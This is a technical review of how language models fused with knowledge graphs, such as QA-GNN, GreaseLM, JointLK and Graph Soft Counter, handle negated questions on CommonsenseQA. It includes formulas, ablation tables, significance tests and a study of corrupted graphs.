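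## The view that joining a language model to a knowledge graph supplies the missing structure

If a language model registers "not" but often fails to act on it, one remedy is to give it a more structured source of facts than word associations. Yasunaga and colleagues follow this reasoning in QA-GNN, which joins a language model to a knowledge graph. They argue that the two have complementary strengths. Language models cover a huge range of facts but reason about them loosely, and negation is the paper's main example. Knowledge graphs have gaps and errors, but they store each fact separately under a named relation, so a system can combine facts one step at a time.

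The toy graph of Spanish cities shows the appeal of this view. Suppose a graph neural network sends +1 from Spain to every city located in Spain and −1 along Spain's "capital" edge, and each city adds up what it receives. Barcelona and Seville end with 1 and Madrid with 0. One step of message passing thus performs the subtraction needed to answer "Which cities in Spain are not its capital?"

The network still needs a way to determine when to send −1. The same edge should send a large positive number for "Which city in Spain is its capital?" The two questions differ in their text, so the text has to influence the graph network. Yasunaga and colleagues object that in earlier fused models, one network encoded the text, another encoded the graph, and neither updated the other.

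### What "not" could do in the earlier systems

*KagNet* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2019) matched the words of a question and an answer choice to entities in ConceptNet and collected the paths of up to three steps between those entities. One network updated each entity's vector from its neighbours' vectors, ignoring the relation labels. A second network then read each path as a sequence of triples, and the system combined the results into one vector for the whole graph.

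The matching step discards common function words, and "not" does not name an entity, so "used for hair" and "not used for hair" produce the same subgraph. Lin and colleagues list negation as one of three kinds of question that KagNet still gets wrong. They blame the matching step, which can lead the system to choose the opposite of the right answer. The graph also added little to a strong encoder. On the development set (questions set aside for tuning), KagNet scored 77.56% with text vectors from RoBERTa, compared with 77.47% for RoBERTa alone.

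MHGRN, from Feng, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Multi-Hop Relational Reasoning for Knowledge-Aware Question Answering*, passes messages along whole paths at once. The number of paths grows exponentially with their length, but the network never has to list them. It gives a path from entity *j* to entity *i* a weight proportional to

exp( f(type of j, x) + Σ δ(relation, x) + Σ τ(relation, next relation) + g(type of i, x) ),

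where *x* is the encoder's summary vector for the question and answer choice, and *f*, *δ*, *τ* and *g* are trained functions. The sums run over the relations on the path. An entity's type records only whether it comes from the question, from the answer choice or from neither.

The text does influence the graph in MHGRN, and also in KagNet, which uses a text vector to determine which paths matter. "Not" could therefore have reached the graph in these systems, but the formula shows how little it could do there. "Hair" and "round brush" have the same type, because both come from the question, so the text vector cannot weaken only the paths from "hair". It could weaken every path that uses the "used for" relation, but that would also weaken the path from "round brush" to painting, if the graph has one. The text vector also stays the same whatever the graph network computes.

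### How QA-GNN works

QA-GNN retrieves a separate subgraph for each answer choice, starting from the entities that the question and the choice mention. The matching that finds these entities is crude. *JointLK* (Sun, Shi and colleagues, 2021) follows the same procedure, and for a question about what people typically do while playing guitar, with "singing" as the choice, the matching finds nine entities, including "typically" and "singe".

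QA-GNN then adds a node for the whole text of the question and the choice, here called the *question node*. One new relation links it to the entities from the question, and another links it to those from the choice. Its starting vector is the encoder's summary of the text, so "not" enters the graph through this node. The other nodes start with vectors that Feng and colleagues prepared by writing ConceptNet's triples as sentences and running them through a language model.

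Next, the system rates how relevant each entity *v* is:

ρ_v = f_head(f_enc([text(z); text(v)])).

Here *z* is the question node, text(z) is the question and the choice, text(v) is the entity's name, and the semicolon joins the two texts. The encoder f_enc turns them into vectors, and f_head, the part of a language model that predicts words, turns the vectors into a probability for the entity's name. Yasunaga and colleagues want low scores for off-topic entities, such as "river bank" and "holiday" in their example. The score probably does little to help directly with negation, because "hair" fits the topic of a question about a round brush whether or not the question contains "not".

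The graph network then updates every vector in five rounds, called layers. In each round, a node *t* adds to its old vector a weighted sum of messages from its neighbours and itself:

new h_t = h_t + f_n( Σ_s α_st m_st ).

In this equation, h_t is the node's vector of 200 numbers, *s* runs over *t* and the nodes with an edge to it, m_st is the message from *s* to *t*, α_st is the weight of that message, and f_n is a small trained network. The message is

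m_st = f_m(h_s, u_s, r_st).

The vector u_s encodes the sender's type (question node, question entity, answer entity or other). The vector r_st encodes the relation on the edge and the types of the two nodes the edge connects. The function f_m is linear, so it only multiplies its inputs by trained numbers and adds the results.

The weight is an attention weight:

γ_st = q_s · k_t / √D,  α_st = exp(γ_st) / Σ_t′ exp(γ_st′).

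The network computes the vector q_s from the sender's vector, type and relevance score. It computes k_t from the same three properties of the receiver and from the relation. The dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the products, and *D* is the number of entries in each vector, 200. The sum in the denominator runs over the sender itself and every node it can send to. Each sender therefore divides a total weight of 1 among its receivers, whereas in most attention mechanisms the receiver divides the weight among its senders.

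Because f_m is linear, each message is the sum of a part for the sender and a part for the relation. The question can't change the part for a relation such as "used for", so it affects an edge's contribution mainly through the attention weight α. If QA-GNN treats an edge differently after "not", the attention weights are a sensible place to look.

After the last layer, the system scores the answer choice *a*:

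P(a) ∝ exp( MLP(z_LM, z_GNN, g) ).

MLP is another small trained network, z_LM is the encoder's original summary of the text, z_GNN is the question node's vector after five rounds, and *g* is a summary of the other nodes. The probabilities of the choices add up to 1. Training adjusts the encoder and the graph network together, based on errors on questions with known answers.

### One round with three nodes

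In this example with invented numbers, the nodes for the question, "round brush" and "hair" are all connected to one another. Each vector has only two numbers, one for hair care and one for art. "Hair" starts at (4, 0) and "round brush", which suits both uses, at (2, 2). The question contains "not used for hair", and the encoder has given the question node the vector (1, 3). To keep the arithmetic short, each message is the sender's vector and f_n changes nothing.

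If the question node's scores γ are 0 for itself, 1.1 for "round brush" and 0 for "hair", their exponentials are about 1, 3 and 1, which gives weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The table also lists weights for the other two senders.

| Sender | Weight to question node | Weight to "round brush" | Weight to "hair" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question node (1, 3) | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| "Round brush" (2, 2) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
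| "Hair" (4, 0) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

"Round brush" receives

0.6 × (1, 3) + 0.4 × (2, 2) + 0.2 × (4, 0) = (2.2, 2.6),

and adding its old vector gives (4.2, 4.6). It was evenly balanced before and now leans slightly towards art. In the same round, the question node moves to (2.8, 4.4) and "hair" to (7, 1). In the next round, "round brush" will pass on its new vector, including what it learned from the question.

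If the question has no "not" and the encoder gives the question node (3, 1) instead, the same weights put "round brush" at (5.4, 3.4), which leans towards hair care. The difference comes entirely from the question node's starting vector, so if the encoder had produced (3, 1) for both questions, the graph would have given both the same result.

In QA-GNN, "not" can affect the graph only through the question node and the relevance scores, both of which the language model computes. The graph therefore can't supply a negation that the language model missed altogether. It can give a weakly registered negation more influence, because each of the five rounds spreads it further, to entities where it can change the answer. Training can also push the language model to put more information about the negation into its summary, because the graph network can use it there. It is reasonable to hope this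 will help if language models fail because they respond too weakly to "not", as the experiments on their internal processing suggest.

To test whether the connection matters, Yasunaga and colleagues removed the edges between the question node and the entities. Accuracy on the development set fell from 76.5% to 74.8%, close to MHGRN's, and most of the gain on negated questions disappeared.

### The round-brush question

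The best-known illustration of QA-GNN is the CommonsenseQA item that asks what a round brush is an example of if it is not used for hair. RoBERTa without a graph picks "hair brush", and QA-GNN picks the correct answer, "art supply".

Yasunaga and colleagues traced the attention weights from the question node to "hair" and "round brush". In the first layer, the question node spread its attention widely. By the last layer, it gave a high weight to "round brush" and a low one to "hair". When they removed the "not", the weight on "hair" was high, and QA-GNN switched its answer to "hair brush". When they replaced "hair" with "art" in the original question, the weight on "art" was low, as it had been for "hair", and the answer was again "hair brush".

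They made similar changes to the question about what a reader may become after having to read a very dry book. The table gives both systems' answers.

| Version of the question | Correct answer | RoBERTa | QA-GNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brush *not* used for hair (original) | art supply | hair brush | art supply |
| Brush used for hair | hair brush | hair brush | hair brush |
| Brush *not* used for art | hair brush | hair brush | hair brush |
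| Very dry book, reader may become (original) | bored | bored | bored |
| Very dry book, reader may *not* become | interested | bored | interested |
| Book that is *not* dry, reader may become | interested | bored | interested |
| Book that is *not* dry, reader may *not* become | bored | bored | interested |

RoBERTa gives the same answer to every version of a question, so it is right whenever the correct answer does not change. QA-GNN gets six of the seven right, changing its answer when it should. Its one error is in the last row, where two negations cancel out but it answers as if there were only one. Yasunaga and colleagues leave double negation to future work.

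The failure suggests a simpler explanation for the six successes. QA-GNN may just avoid the choice that goes with the topic whenever the question contains a "not". A system following that rule would avoid "hair brush" when the question mentions hair, "art supply" when it mentions art, and "bored" when it mentions a dry book. The rule gives exactly QA-GNN's seven answers, including the wrong one. It ignores the scope of the "not", so it would also mislead the system on a question whose "not" has no bearing on the answer. Seven versions of two chosen questions can't show whether QA-GNN follows this rule or something better.

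### What attention weights can and cannot show

An attention weight measures how strongly the network scaled one message, so comparing weights across versions of a question can show whether the wording changed how information moves through the graph. The wording did change this for the round brush question, and the changes for "hair" and "art" were consistent.

It is harder to conclude that the change in weights produced the answer. The network multiplies each weight by a message, and a large message with a small weight can matter more than a small message with a large weight. Each node also keeps its old vector, so information from earlier rounds remains even if later weights are low. z_LM also goes directly into the final score, so the text alone could decide the answer while the weights in the graph changed for unrelated reasons.

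By the formula, the weight from the question node to "hair" is the share of the question node's outgoing message that goes to "hair". A low value means that "hair" receives little information about the question. How much "hair" contributes to the question node depends on a separate weight, from "hair" to the question node.

The interpretation is also flawed, because giving little weight to "hair" is not the same as excluding hair. If the network ignored "hair", the question would become "What is a round brush an example of?", and "hair brush" would be a good answer. To choose "art supply", the system has to use the fact that hair is ruled out, so information about hair must affect the score somewhere. A low weight on "hair" can't be the whole explanation, and it could even be a sign that the network handles the negation elsewhere.

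A stronger test would change the weight on "hair" while the system answers and see whether the answer changes. Researchers have done this to attention heads in language models, but Yasunaga and colleagues did not do it for single edges. They removed all the question node's edges, which shows that the connection as a whole helps, but not how it helps with any particular question. Hao, Xie and Zhang (2022), who built *ACENet*, one of QA-GNN's successors, list among their work's limitations that models of this kind are usually "not interpretable enough".

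### The pilot on logical queries

Yasunaga and colleagues also give a more direct reason to expect a graph neural network to handle negation. Other researchers had shown that such networks can learn to imitate algorithms that run on graphs. Answering a logical query is one of these algorithms, and an ordinary question can be seen as a loosely worded query. Their example asks for the presidents of European countries that have not held the World Cup. As a formula, it is roughly

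find P such that, for some country V: located(Europe, V) AND NOT held(World Cup, V) AND president(V, P).

In a pilot study, QA-GNN was trained to answer queries like this on FB15k, a standard test graph. It had a correct answer among its top three for 40% of queries (a measure called Hit@3), compared with 15% for a language model without the graph network.

This is a large difference, but the test set mixed queries containing negation with others that only chain several relations together, and the paper reports a single score for all of them. If a fifth of the queries contained a NOT (the paper doesn't give the share), QA-GNN could have scored 15 on those, no better than the language model, and still reached 40 overall by scoring about 46 on the rest.

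The pilot also left out the step at which language models go wrong, which is reading "not" in an English sentence. In a logical query, someone has already decided what the NOT applies to. The comparison also does not separate the effect of the graph's structure from that of its content. The language model may have done worse because it lacked the facts, and the paper doesn't report whether it received the relevant triples as text. The pilot supports the claim that a graph network is useful for complex queries over a graph, but it provides no specific evidence about negation. A score of 40 is also modest for a task that a database program can do without error if the graph contains the necessary triples.

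### Giving the graph more than one vector for the question

QA-GNN compresses the whole question into one vector before the graph network starts. In a long question, that vector has to encode "not" along with everything else in the text. Two of its successors, JointLK and GreaseLM, try to remove this bottleneck.

JointLK keeps a separate vector for every token and lets each token interact with each entity. For token *i*, with vector q_i, and entity *j*, with vector x_j, the strength of the connection is

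S_ij = w · [q_i ; x_j ; q_i ∘ x_j],

where ∘ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, the semicolons join the three pieces into one long vector, and *w* holds trained numbers. The system uses these strengths in both directions, so that each entity gathers information from the tokens most relevant to it and each token gathers information from the entities. The "hair" node can now draw directly on the token "not", or on the token "hair", whose vector may already reflect the "not" nearby. JointLK repeats the exchange in five layers.

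After each exchange, JointLK also deletes the 8% of entities that received the least attention from the text, so about 66% (0.92⁵) remain after five layers. For the guitar question it removed "wood" and "burn", which probably came in through "singe". Pruning cleans up a noisy graph, but it is risky for negated questions because the system needs to know what to exclude, and an entity that the text seems to dismiss could easily be deleted.

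Sun and colleagues sorted 100 of JointLK's errors and attributed 39 to missing evidence, 25 to answer choices that could not be told apart using the graph, and 23 to questions that were long or described a complicated scene. Negation was not one of the categories, so they don't report how many errors it caused.

GreaseLM, from Zhang, Bosselut and colleagues (2022), in *GREASELM*, takes a different route. The encoder reads the text in 19 ordinary layers. In five further layers, encoder and graph network work in parallel, and after each layer they exchange information through a special token in the text and a special node in the graph. A small network takes the vectors of the two, mixes them and returns an updated vector to each side:

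[h_int ; e_int] = MInt([h_int ; e_int]),

where h_int is the vector of the special token, e_int is that of the special node, and MInt is the mixing network. In the next layer, all the other tokens can read from the special token and the linked entities can read from the special node. The exchange still goes through one pair of vectors, but it happens five times, and the text's own vectors can change in response to the graph. In QA-GNN, the graph changes the question node, but the encoder never rereads the words.

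Zhang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a question about what is unlikely to get bugs on its windshield. GreaseLM correctly answers "airplane", while QA-GNN answers "motor vehicle". GreaseLM's attention to "bug" rises in the middle layers and falls by the last one, while QA-GNN's keeps rising. Zhang and colleagues read the fall as a sensible response to "unlikely". But the answer depends on where bugs can and can't go, so it isn't obvious that a good system should reduce its attention to "bug". The two sets of weights also may not be comparable. As the papers write their formulas, the weights sum to one over the messages each node sends in QA-GNN, but over the messages each node receives in GreaseLM.

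### Changing the relevance scores and comparing the choices

QA-GNN computes its relevance scores once, before the graph network runs. Zheng and Kordjamshidi (2022), in *Dynamic Relevance Graph Network for Knowledge-Aware Question Answering*, recompute them in every layer. Their system, DRGN, takes the relevance of two nodes to each other to be the product of their current vectors,

M_ij = h_i · h_j,

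for every pair of nodes, including the question node. It uses these numbers to scale the messages between neighbours, and then uses them again to mix every node's vector with those of all the others, whether or not the graph has an edge between them. The main purpose is to make up for missing edges. In one example, a student who practises the guitar spends his free period in the music room, but the subgraph has no edge from "guitar" to "playing instrument". The two vectors are similar enough for DRGN to connect them anyway.

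Zheng and Kordjamshidi describe better handling of negation as a by-product. The question node's relevance to each entity changes as its vector changes, so the "not" can affect that relevance at every layer. In their example, a question about playing baseball, MHGRN, QA-GNN and DRGN all follow the same path when there is no negation, from playing baseball to the fact that baseball is fun to play. When the question is negated, MHGRN keeps to that path, while QA-GNN and DRGN both find one that leads to the right answer, DRGN in fewer steps. The two systems with a question node therefore do better than the one without, but DRGN's answer is no better than QA-GNN's.

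The new connections also weaken the argument that a graph supplies structure. That argument relied on the graph's relations being explicit, so that a system can keep "capital" apart from "located in". A connection based on similar vectors has no relation attached to it. It is closer to the word associations that a language model already has, and those associations make "hair brush" such an attractive answer.

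ACENet compares the answer choices while it processes them. All the other systems score each choice separately, on its own subgraph, and compare only the final scores. Lin and colleagues had already noted that KagNet did badly when several choices were plausible, because it never compared them. In ACENet, the question nodes of the different choices exchange information by attention before the graph network starts and again between its layers. Each question node is connected to every entity in its subgraph. ACENet also sets a weight for each edge, so the network can discount irrelevant relations as well as irrelevant entities.

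For the round brush, this means the graph for "art supply" can use information from the graph for "hair brush". That could help with negation, since a negated question often includes a tempting choice that the "not" rules out. But Hao and colleagues designed this exchange to separate similar choices in general, and their worked example, about a man who needs money because he fears losing his house, contains no negation.

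Each paper tested its main components by removing or adding them one at a time. The table gives accuracy on all questions in the CommonsenseQA development set, negated or not.

| System | Component | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| QA-GNN | Edges between question node and entities | 74.8% | 76.5% |
| QA-GNN | Relevance scores | 75.6% | 76.5% |
| JointLK | Two-way attention and pruning | 76.6% | 77.9% |
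| JointLK | Pruning only | 77.4% | 77.9% |
| GreaseLM | Exchange between text and graph | 76.5% | 78.5% |
| DRGN | Question node | 73.7% | 74.9% |
| DRGN | Relevance recomputed in each layer | 74.9% | 78.2% |
| ACENet | Exchange between choices, and edge and node weights | 76.3% | 78.5% |

The set has 1,221 questions, so one percentage point is about 12 of them, and the researchers also used these questions to tune their systems. Every component helps by this measure, but the results do not fully support the argument for closer fusion. When Zhang and colleagues let GreaseLM's text and graph exchange information in every other layer instead of every layer, accuracy was 76.3%, slightly lower than with no exchange at all. If more exchange were what mattered, some should have been better than none. They suggest that skipping layers makes it harder for the two networks to learn consistent vectors.

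## Whether the reported gains on negated questions come from the graph

Most of the published evidence that fused models handle negation better comes from the small share of questions in one dataset, CommonsenseQA, that contain a negating word. Yasunaga and colleagues used a list of negating words to pick out these questions in the test split, then scored five systems on them. Zheng and Kordjamshidi later added DRGN to the comparison. The JointLK, GreaseLM and ACENet papers report results on negated questions only for the development set, so the table includes only their overall scores. All the systems are built on RoBERTa-large.

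| System | All test questions | Negated test questions | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, no graph | 68.7% | 54.2% | 14.5 |
| KagNet | 69.0% | 54.2% | 14.8 |
| MHGRN | 71.1% | 54.8% | 16.3 |
| QA-GNN without the edges from the question node | 71.5% | 55.1% | 16.4 |
| QA-GNN | 73.4% | 58.8% | 14.6 |
| DRGN | 74.0% or 75.0% | 60.1% | 13.9 or 14.9 |
| GreaseLM | 74.2% | – | – |
| JointLK | 74.4% | – | – |
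| ACENet | 74.7% | – | – |

DRGN has two overall scores because its paper gives 74.0% in the main results and 75.0% next to the score for negated questions.

Yasunaga and colleagues find that, on negated questions, KagNet gains nothing over RoBERTa, MHGRN gains 0.6 points, and QA-GNN gains 4.6. Cutting the edges between QA-GNN's question node and the entities lowers its score on negated questions by 3.7 points, leaving a gain of only 0.9. The same change lowers its score on all questions by 1.9 points, so the edges seem to matter about twice as much when a question contains a negation. This is the best evidence for the fused approach, because those edges are the main route by which "not" can reach the graph.

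QA-GNN gains 4.7 points over RoBERTa on all questions and 4.6 on negated ones, so the gap between the two scores is almost the same as for RoBERTa alone. It makes 15% fewer errors than RoBERTa overall, but only 10% fewer on negated questions. MHGRN, unusually, gained almost entirely on questions without a negation. QA-GNN improved about equally on both kinds, as we would expect from a system that simply has more information about objects such as brushes and books.

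The difference in the last column is a poor measure of how badly a system handles "not", because questions with a negation may be harder for other reasons, and nobody reported how well people do on them. On the development set, the difference for QA-GNN is only 5 to 10 points, depending on who picked the questions.

### From percentages to questions

Yasunaga and colleagues don't state how many negated questions they found. Three other teams found between 83 and 133 negated questions among the 1,221 in the development set. The test split is about the same size, so if the share is similar, QA-GNN's 4.6-point gain over RoBERTa comes to four to six questions. Its lead over the version of itself without the linking edges would be three to five questions, and DRGN's lead over QA-GNN would be one or two.

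No such guess is necessary for the development set, because the papers give the number of negated questions in it and the percentages convert to whole numbers of questions.

| Reported by | Negated questions found | System | Right on negated questions | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 133 | QA-GNN | 96 | 72.2% |
| | | JointLK | 100 | 75.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 83 | RoBERTa | 53 | 63.8% |
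| | | QA-GNN | 55 | 66.2% |
| | | GreaseLM | 58 | 69.9% |
| Hao and colleagues | 114 | QA-GNN | 82 | 71.9% |
| | | GreaseLM | 85 | 74.6% |
| | | ACENet | 86 | 75.4% |

JointLK's lead of 3.0 points amounts to four questions, though Sun and colleagues describe it as a big boost and a sign of strength in reasoning about negation. ACENet leads GreaseLM by one question.

An exact sign test shows how easily chance could produce leads of this size. Two systems differ only on the questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong. If the systems were equally good, each of those questions would be as likely to favour one system as the other, like a coin toss. If *n* questions separate the systems and all of them favour the same one, the probability of a split at least that lopsided, in either direction, is

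p = 2 × (1/2)ⁿ.

The papers report only totals, not which questions each system got right, so *n* is unknown. The most favourable assumption for a new system is that it got right every question the old one did, plus a few more. In that case, *n* equals the lead.

| Comparison | Lead in questions | Smallest possible p |
|---|---|---|
| JointLK over QA-GNN | 4 of 133 | 0.125 |
| GreaseLM over QA-GNN | 3 of 83 | 0.25 |
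| GreaseLM over RoBERTa | 5 of 83 | 0.0625 |
| ACENet over QA-GNN | 4 of 114 | 0.125 |
| ACENet over GreaseLM | 1 of 114 | 1 |

Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if p is below 0.05. No comparison in the table meets that threshold, which requires a lead of at least six questions even when none go the other way.

The favourable assumption is also unrealistic. *GNN is a Counter?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compared training runs of one system on the CommonsenseQA test split. The system's accuracy was about 74%, but two runs were both right on only 69% of the questions. Each run therefore got roughly 5% of the questions right that the other got wrong, although only chance differed between them. If JointLK and QA-GNN disagreed that often on the 133 negated questions, exactly one of them would be right on about 14. A lead of four would then be a split of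 nine to five, for which p is 0.42.

Other comparisons also suggest that this much noise is normal. On OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, three runs of QA-GNN scored 64.8%, 68.4% and 70.2%. On the CommonsenseQA development set, RoBERTa without a graph scores 73.1% in most of these papers but 69.6% in Zheng and Kordjamshidi's, a difference as large as QA-GNN's gain over RoBERTa on that set. Hao and colleagues' breakdown is also slightly inconsistent. GreaseLM has 963 correct answers in total when the development questions are split by negation, but 960 when they are split by the number of prepositions or entities. GreaseLM's lead over QA-GNN on the negated questions is also three questions.

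The reported leads all favor fused models, which is some evidence that fusion helps. GreaseLM beat QA-GNN by three questions in its developers' own test and by three again in Hao and colleagues' test. But the two tests used the same 1,221 questions, so they are far from independent. Sun and colleagues also used these questions to choose the share of entities that JointLK deletes.

### What the word lists select

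Each team made its own list of negating words, and the choice of list seems to affect the results. Sun and colleagues selected their 133 questions with a list that includes "never", "unlikely", "don't" and "couldn't". Zhang and colleagues, who mention "no" and "never" as examples, found 83 in the same development set. QA-GNN scores 66.2% on the smaller selection and 72.2% on the larger one. The two teams probably trained separate copies of QA-GNN, so some of this six-point gap may come from training, but the gap is larger than any lead that one fused model has over another.

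A word list also picks up questions in which the negation makes no difference to the answer. Hossain and colleagues found that 45% of the negated questions in CommonsenseQA were like this. If the same share holds here, a system could ignore every "not" and still answer about 60 of the 133 questions correctly. JointLK's four extra correct answers could be among those 60.

Matching each negated question with its affirmative version would show whether a system's answer changes when it should, but none of these subsets contains such pairs. A system that learns that round brushes are useful for painting will do better on the question about a brush that is not used for hair, even if it handles "not" no better than before. Researchers have tested language models without graphs on over 100,000 matched pairs, but for the fused models there are only the seven handmade versions of two questions that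 Yasunaga and colleagues tried on QA-GNN.

Without pairs, the next best check is whether a system gains more on negated questions than on the rest. Sun and colleagues' figures imply that JointLK got 13 more of the 1,088 other questions right than QA-GNN did, a gain of 1.2 points. At that rate it would have gained 1.6 of the 133 negated questions, but it gained 4. By the same calculation, ACENet would have gained 2.0 negated questions over QA-GNN, and it gained 4. GreaseLM would have gained 1.7 over QA-GNN, based on its gain on all questions, and it gained 3. The part of each lead specific to negation is therefore between 1 and 2.5 questions.

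The comparison with RoBERTa is similar. GreaseLM scored 5.4 points higher overall, which would mean 4.5 more correct answers on the negated questions if the gain were spread evenly, and it got 5 more. Its gain was larger on the 167 questions with a hedging word, such as "sometimes" or "maybe", where it got 13 more right, or 7.8 points. GreaseLM is clearly better than RoBERTa on CommonsenseQA, but the improvement isn't concentrated on negation.

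### A graph module that only counts edges

Wang and colleagues asked whether the graph networks in these systems reason at all. They first pruned KagNet, MHGRN and QA-GNN with a method that removes trained parameters where doing so doesn't reduce accuracy. All three systems could do without the entities' starting vectors, and QA-GNN could also do without the layer that processes the relevance scores. The layers that compute QA-GNN's attention weights kept only a small share of their parameters, but the part that encodes each edge's relation and the types of its two nodes was hard to prune. The pruned QA-GNN scored 73.6% on the test split, compared with 73.4% before pruning.

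In the round brush example, the evidence that QA-GNN understood "not used for hair" was a change in its attention weights. If most of the components that produce those weights can be removed without any loss of accuracy, the weights probably have little effect on most answers. However, Wang and colleagues measured accuracy across all questions, so the weights could still matter for the few that contain a negation.

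They then built the simplest graph module they could, called Graph Soft Counter. A small network reads the relation on an edge and the types of the nodes at its ends and turns them into one number between 0 and 1, the edge's *soft count*. The rest of the module is addition. In the first of two rounds, every node adds up the counts of its incoming edges. In the second, each edge passes on its own count plus the total of the node it comes from. The graph score of answer choice *a* is what arrives at the question node *q*:

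G(a) = Σ_s ( c_sq + Σ_u c_us ),

where *s* runs over the nodes with an edge to *q*, *u* runs over the nodes with an edge to *s*, and c_us is the soft count of the edge from *u* to *s*. The system adds this to RoBERTa's score for the text and picks the choice with the highest sum.

| Graph module | Trained numbers in the module | Development set | Test split |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (RoBERTa alone) | – | 73.1% | 68.7% |
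| KagNet | 700,000 | 73.5% | 69.0% |
| MHGRN | 547,000 | 74.5% | 71.1% |
| QA-GNN | 2,845,000 | 76.5% | 73.4% |
| Graph Soft Counter | 3,000 | 79.1% | 74.5% |

Graph Soft Counter also beat QA-GNN on OpenBookQA, by 70.3% to 67.8%. An even cruder version, which counts how often each kind of edge occurs and feeds the counts to a small network, scored 74.1% on the CommonsenseQA test split. JointLK, GreaseLM and ACENet, with their elaborate exchanges between text and graph, are all within 0.3 points of Graph Soft Counter on that split. On the official hidden test set, the counter barely beat QA-GNN, by 76.2% to 76.1%. But if a module with a thousandth of the trained parameters does equally well, the larger one doesn't need its extra capacity for reasoning to get that score.

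The results suggest that the graph is useful, because the counter adds almost six points to RoBERTa's test accuracy. It appears to contribute a measure of how closely an answer is connected to the things the question mentions.

### Why counting cannot represent "not"

The soft count of an edge depends on its relation and the types of its nodes, not on the text of the question. A question and its negated version produce the same subgraph, as they did in KagNet, so each answer choice has the same G(a) with or without the "not".

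Suppose that "hair brush" is connected to both "hair" and "round brush", while "art supply" is connected only to "round brush". Each connection appears in the graph as two edges, one in each direction. If each edge has a count of 0.3 (an invented number), the extra connection gives "hair brush" a lead of 0.6. This lead helps when the brush is used for hair, but it remains when the brush is not, and the text score then has to put "art supply" ahead by more than 0.6. The graph score then acts like the word associations that mislead language models.

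Soft counts are also always positive, so an extra edge can never lower an answer's score. ConceptNet has a few negative relations, including "does not desire". Between two question entities, this relation has a soft count of 0.70 and "desires" has 0.89, so both raise the score. But neither affects which answer wins, because edges between question entities are the same for all five choices.

A system that combines Graph Soft Counter with RoBERTa can still respond to "not", but only through RoBERTa, the language model that reads the question. The two are trained together, so RoBERTa may learn to compensate for the counter's bias.

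Wang and colleagues mention negation as a weakness of language models but give no score for Graph Soft Counter on negated questions. The later tables of negated questions for DRGN and ACENet also omit it. This is the most useful missing number in the debate. If Graph Soft Counter matched QA-GNN's 58.8% on the negated test questions, the gain could not depend on "not" reaching the graph. If it scored about 55%, like MHGRN, that would be good evidence that QA-GNN's question node does something that counting can't. The experiment would be quick, since Graph Soft Counter trains in about two hours on one graphics processor.

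### Corrupting the graph

The argument for fusing a language model with a graph depends on the system using the facts in the graph. Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*. They trained fused models on the real graph, froze them, and then altered every edge to make the facts wrong before testing the models again.

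They damaged the graph in several ways. *Relation swapping* exchanges the relations of two randomly chosen edges. *Relation replacement* gives an edge the relation that a separate model scored as least plausible for its two entities. *Edge rewiring* connects an entity to one that was not its neighbour, and *edge deletion* removes all but ten of the edges in the graph. They also trained a program by trial and error to replace relations so that the graph became as implausible as possible while the model's accuracy stayed high.

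In the toy graph of Spanish cities, swapping the "capital" label on the edge between Spain and Madrid with the "located in" label on Barcelona's edge would make Barcelona the capital. A database query for cities that are not the capital would then return Madrid but not Barcelona. Any system that follows the named relations should fail in a similar way.

Raman and colleagues found that they could corrupt the graph extensively with little or no effect on performance, in both commonsense question answering and product recommendation. Their question-answering experiments used CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, with ConceptNet as the graph. They conclude that the results cast doubt on whether these models reason about the graph's information, and on explanations drawn from the models' attention weights.

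This need not conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that the edge encoder was the part they couldn't prune, because that part receives the types of the two nodes as well as the relation. Changing only the relations preserves which entities are connected and which of them come from the question or the answer, so a model that relied mainly on connections between question and answer would lose little accuracy. Rewiring and deletion destroy those connections too, so if accuracy holds up under these changes, the model must be answering largely from the text.

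This implies that these models can't be performing the subtraction that makes a graph attractive for negated questions, because subtraction needs the relations to be right. The study is clearly limited as evidence about QA-GNN, though, because it tested MHGRN and a simpler path-based model, which are both older than QA-GNN, have no question node, and used the small version of BERT as their encoder. Raman and colleagues also didn't separate out negated questions. MHGRN barely improved on those anyway, so the more interesting experiment would be to corrupt the graph for QA-GNN or GreaseLM and see whether the gains on negated questions remain.

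### Replies from the fused-model side

Hao and colleagues accept part of the criticism. They cite Graph Soft Counter as proof that edges matter, and they designed ACENet to give each edge a weight that depends on the question. ACENet scored 74.7% on the test split, 0.2 points above Graph Soft Counter, and 78.5% on the development set, 0.6 points below it. Zheng and Kordjamshidi describe Graph Soft Counter as parallel work and call their own overall results competitive with it.

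Yasunaga, Bosselut and colleagues (2022), some of whom had developed QA-GNN and GreaseLM, offered a more ambitious response in *Deep Bidirectional Language-Knowledge Graph Pretraining*, though they present it as an extension of those systems and not as an answer to the critics. They argue that earlier fused models learned too little about combining text and graph because they trained only on particular question sets. Their system, DRAGON, has GreaseLM's architecture, but they train it first on a large collection of books paired with subgraphs of ConceptNet and only then on questions.

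DRAGON learns two tasks at once. One is BERT's original task of predicting hidden words, except that the model can also use the subgraph. If the text has a gap where "art supplies" should be, a path in the graph from "round brush" to "art supply" can help to fill it. The other is *link prediction*, in which the developers remove some edges from the subgraph and train the model to tell the removed triples from random ones. A common way to score a triple, and one of three they tried, is

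φ(h, r, t) = −‖h + r − t‖,

where *h*, *r* and *t* are the vectors of the first entity, the relation and the second entity. A triple scores well if adding the relation's vector to the first entity's vector lands close to the second entity's.

Link prediction is relevant to the corrupted-graph result, since a model can't score "capital" and "located in" differently unless it represents the relations. It also gives the model some practice with false statements, because it treats random triples as false. This is a mild form of the closed-world assumption, as a few of those triples may be true but missing from ConceptNet. But neither task requires the model to connect a false triple with the word "not" in a sentence.

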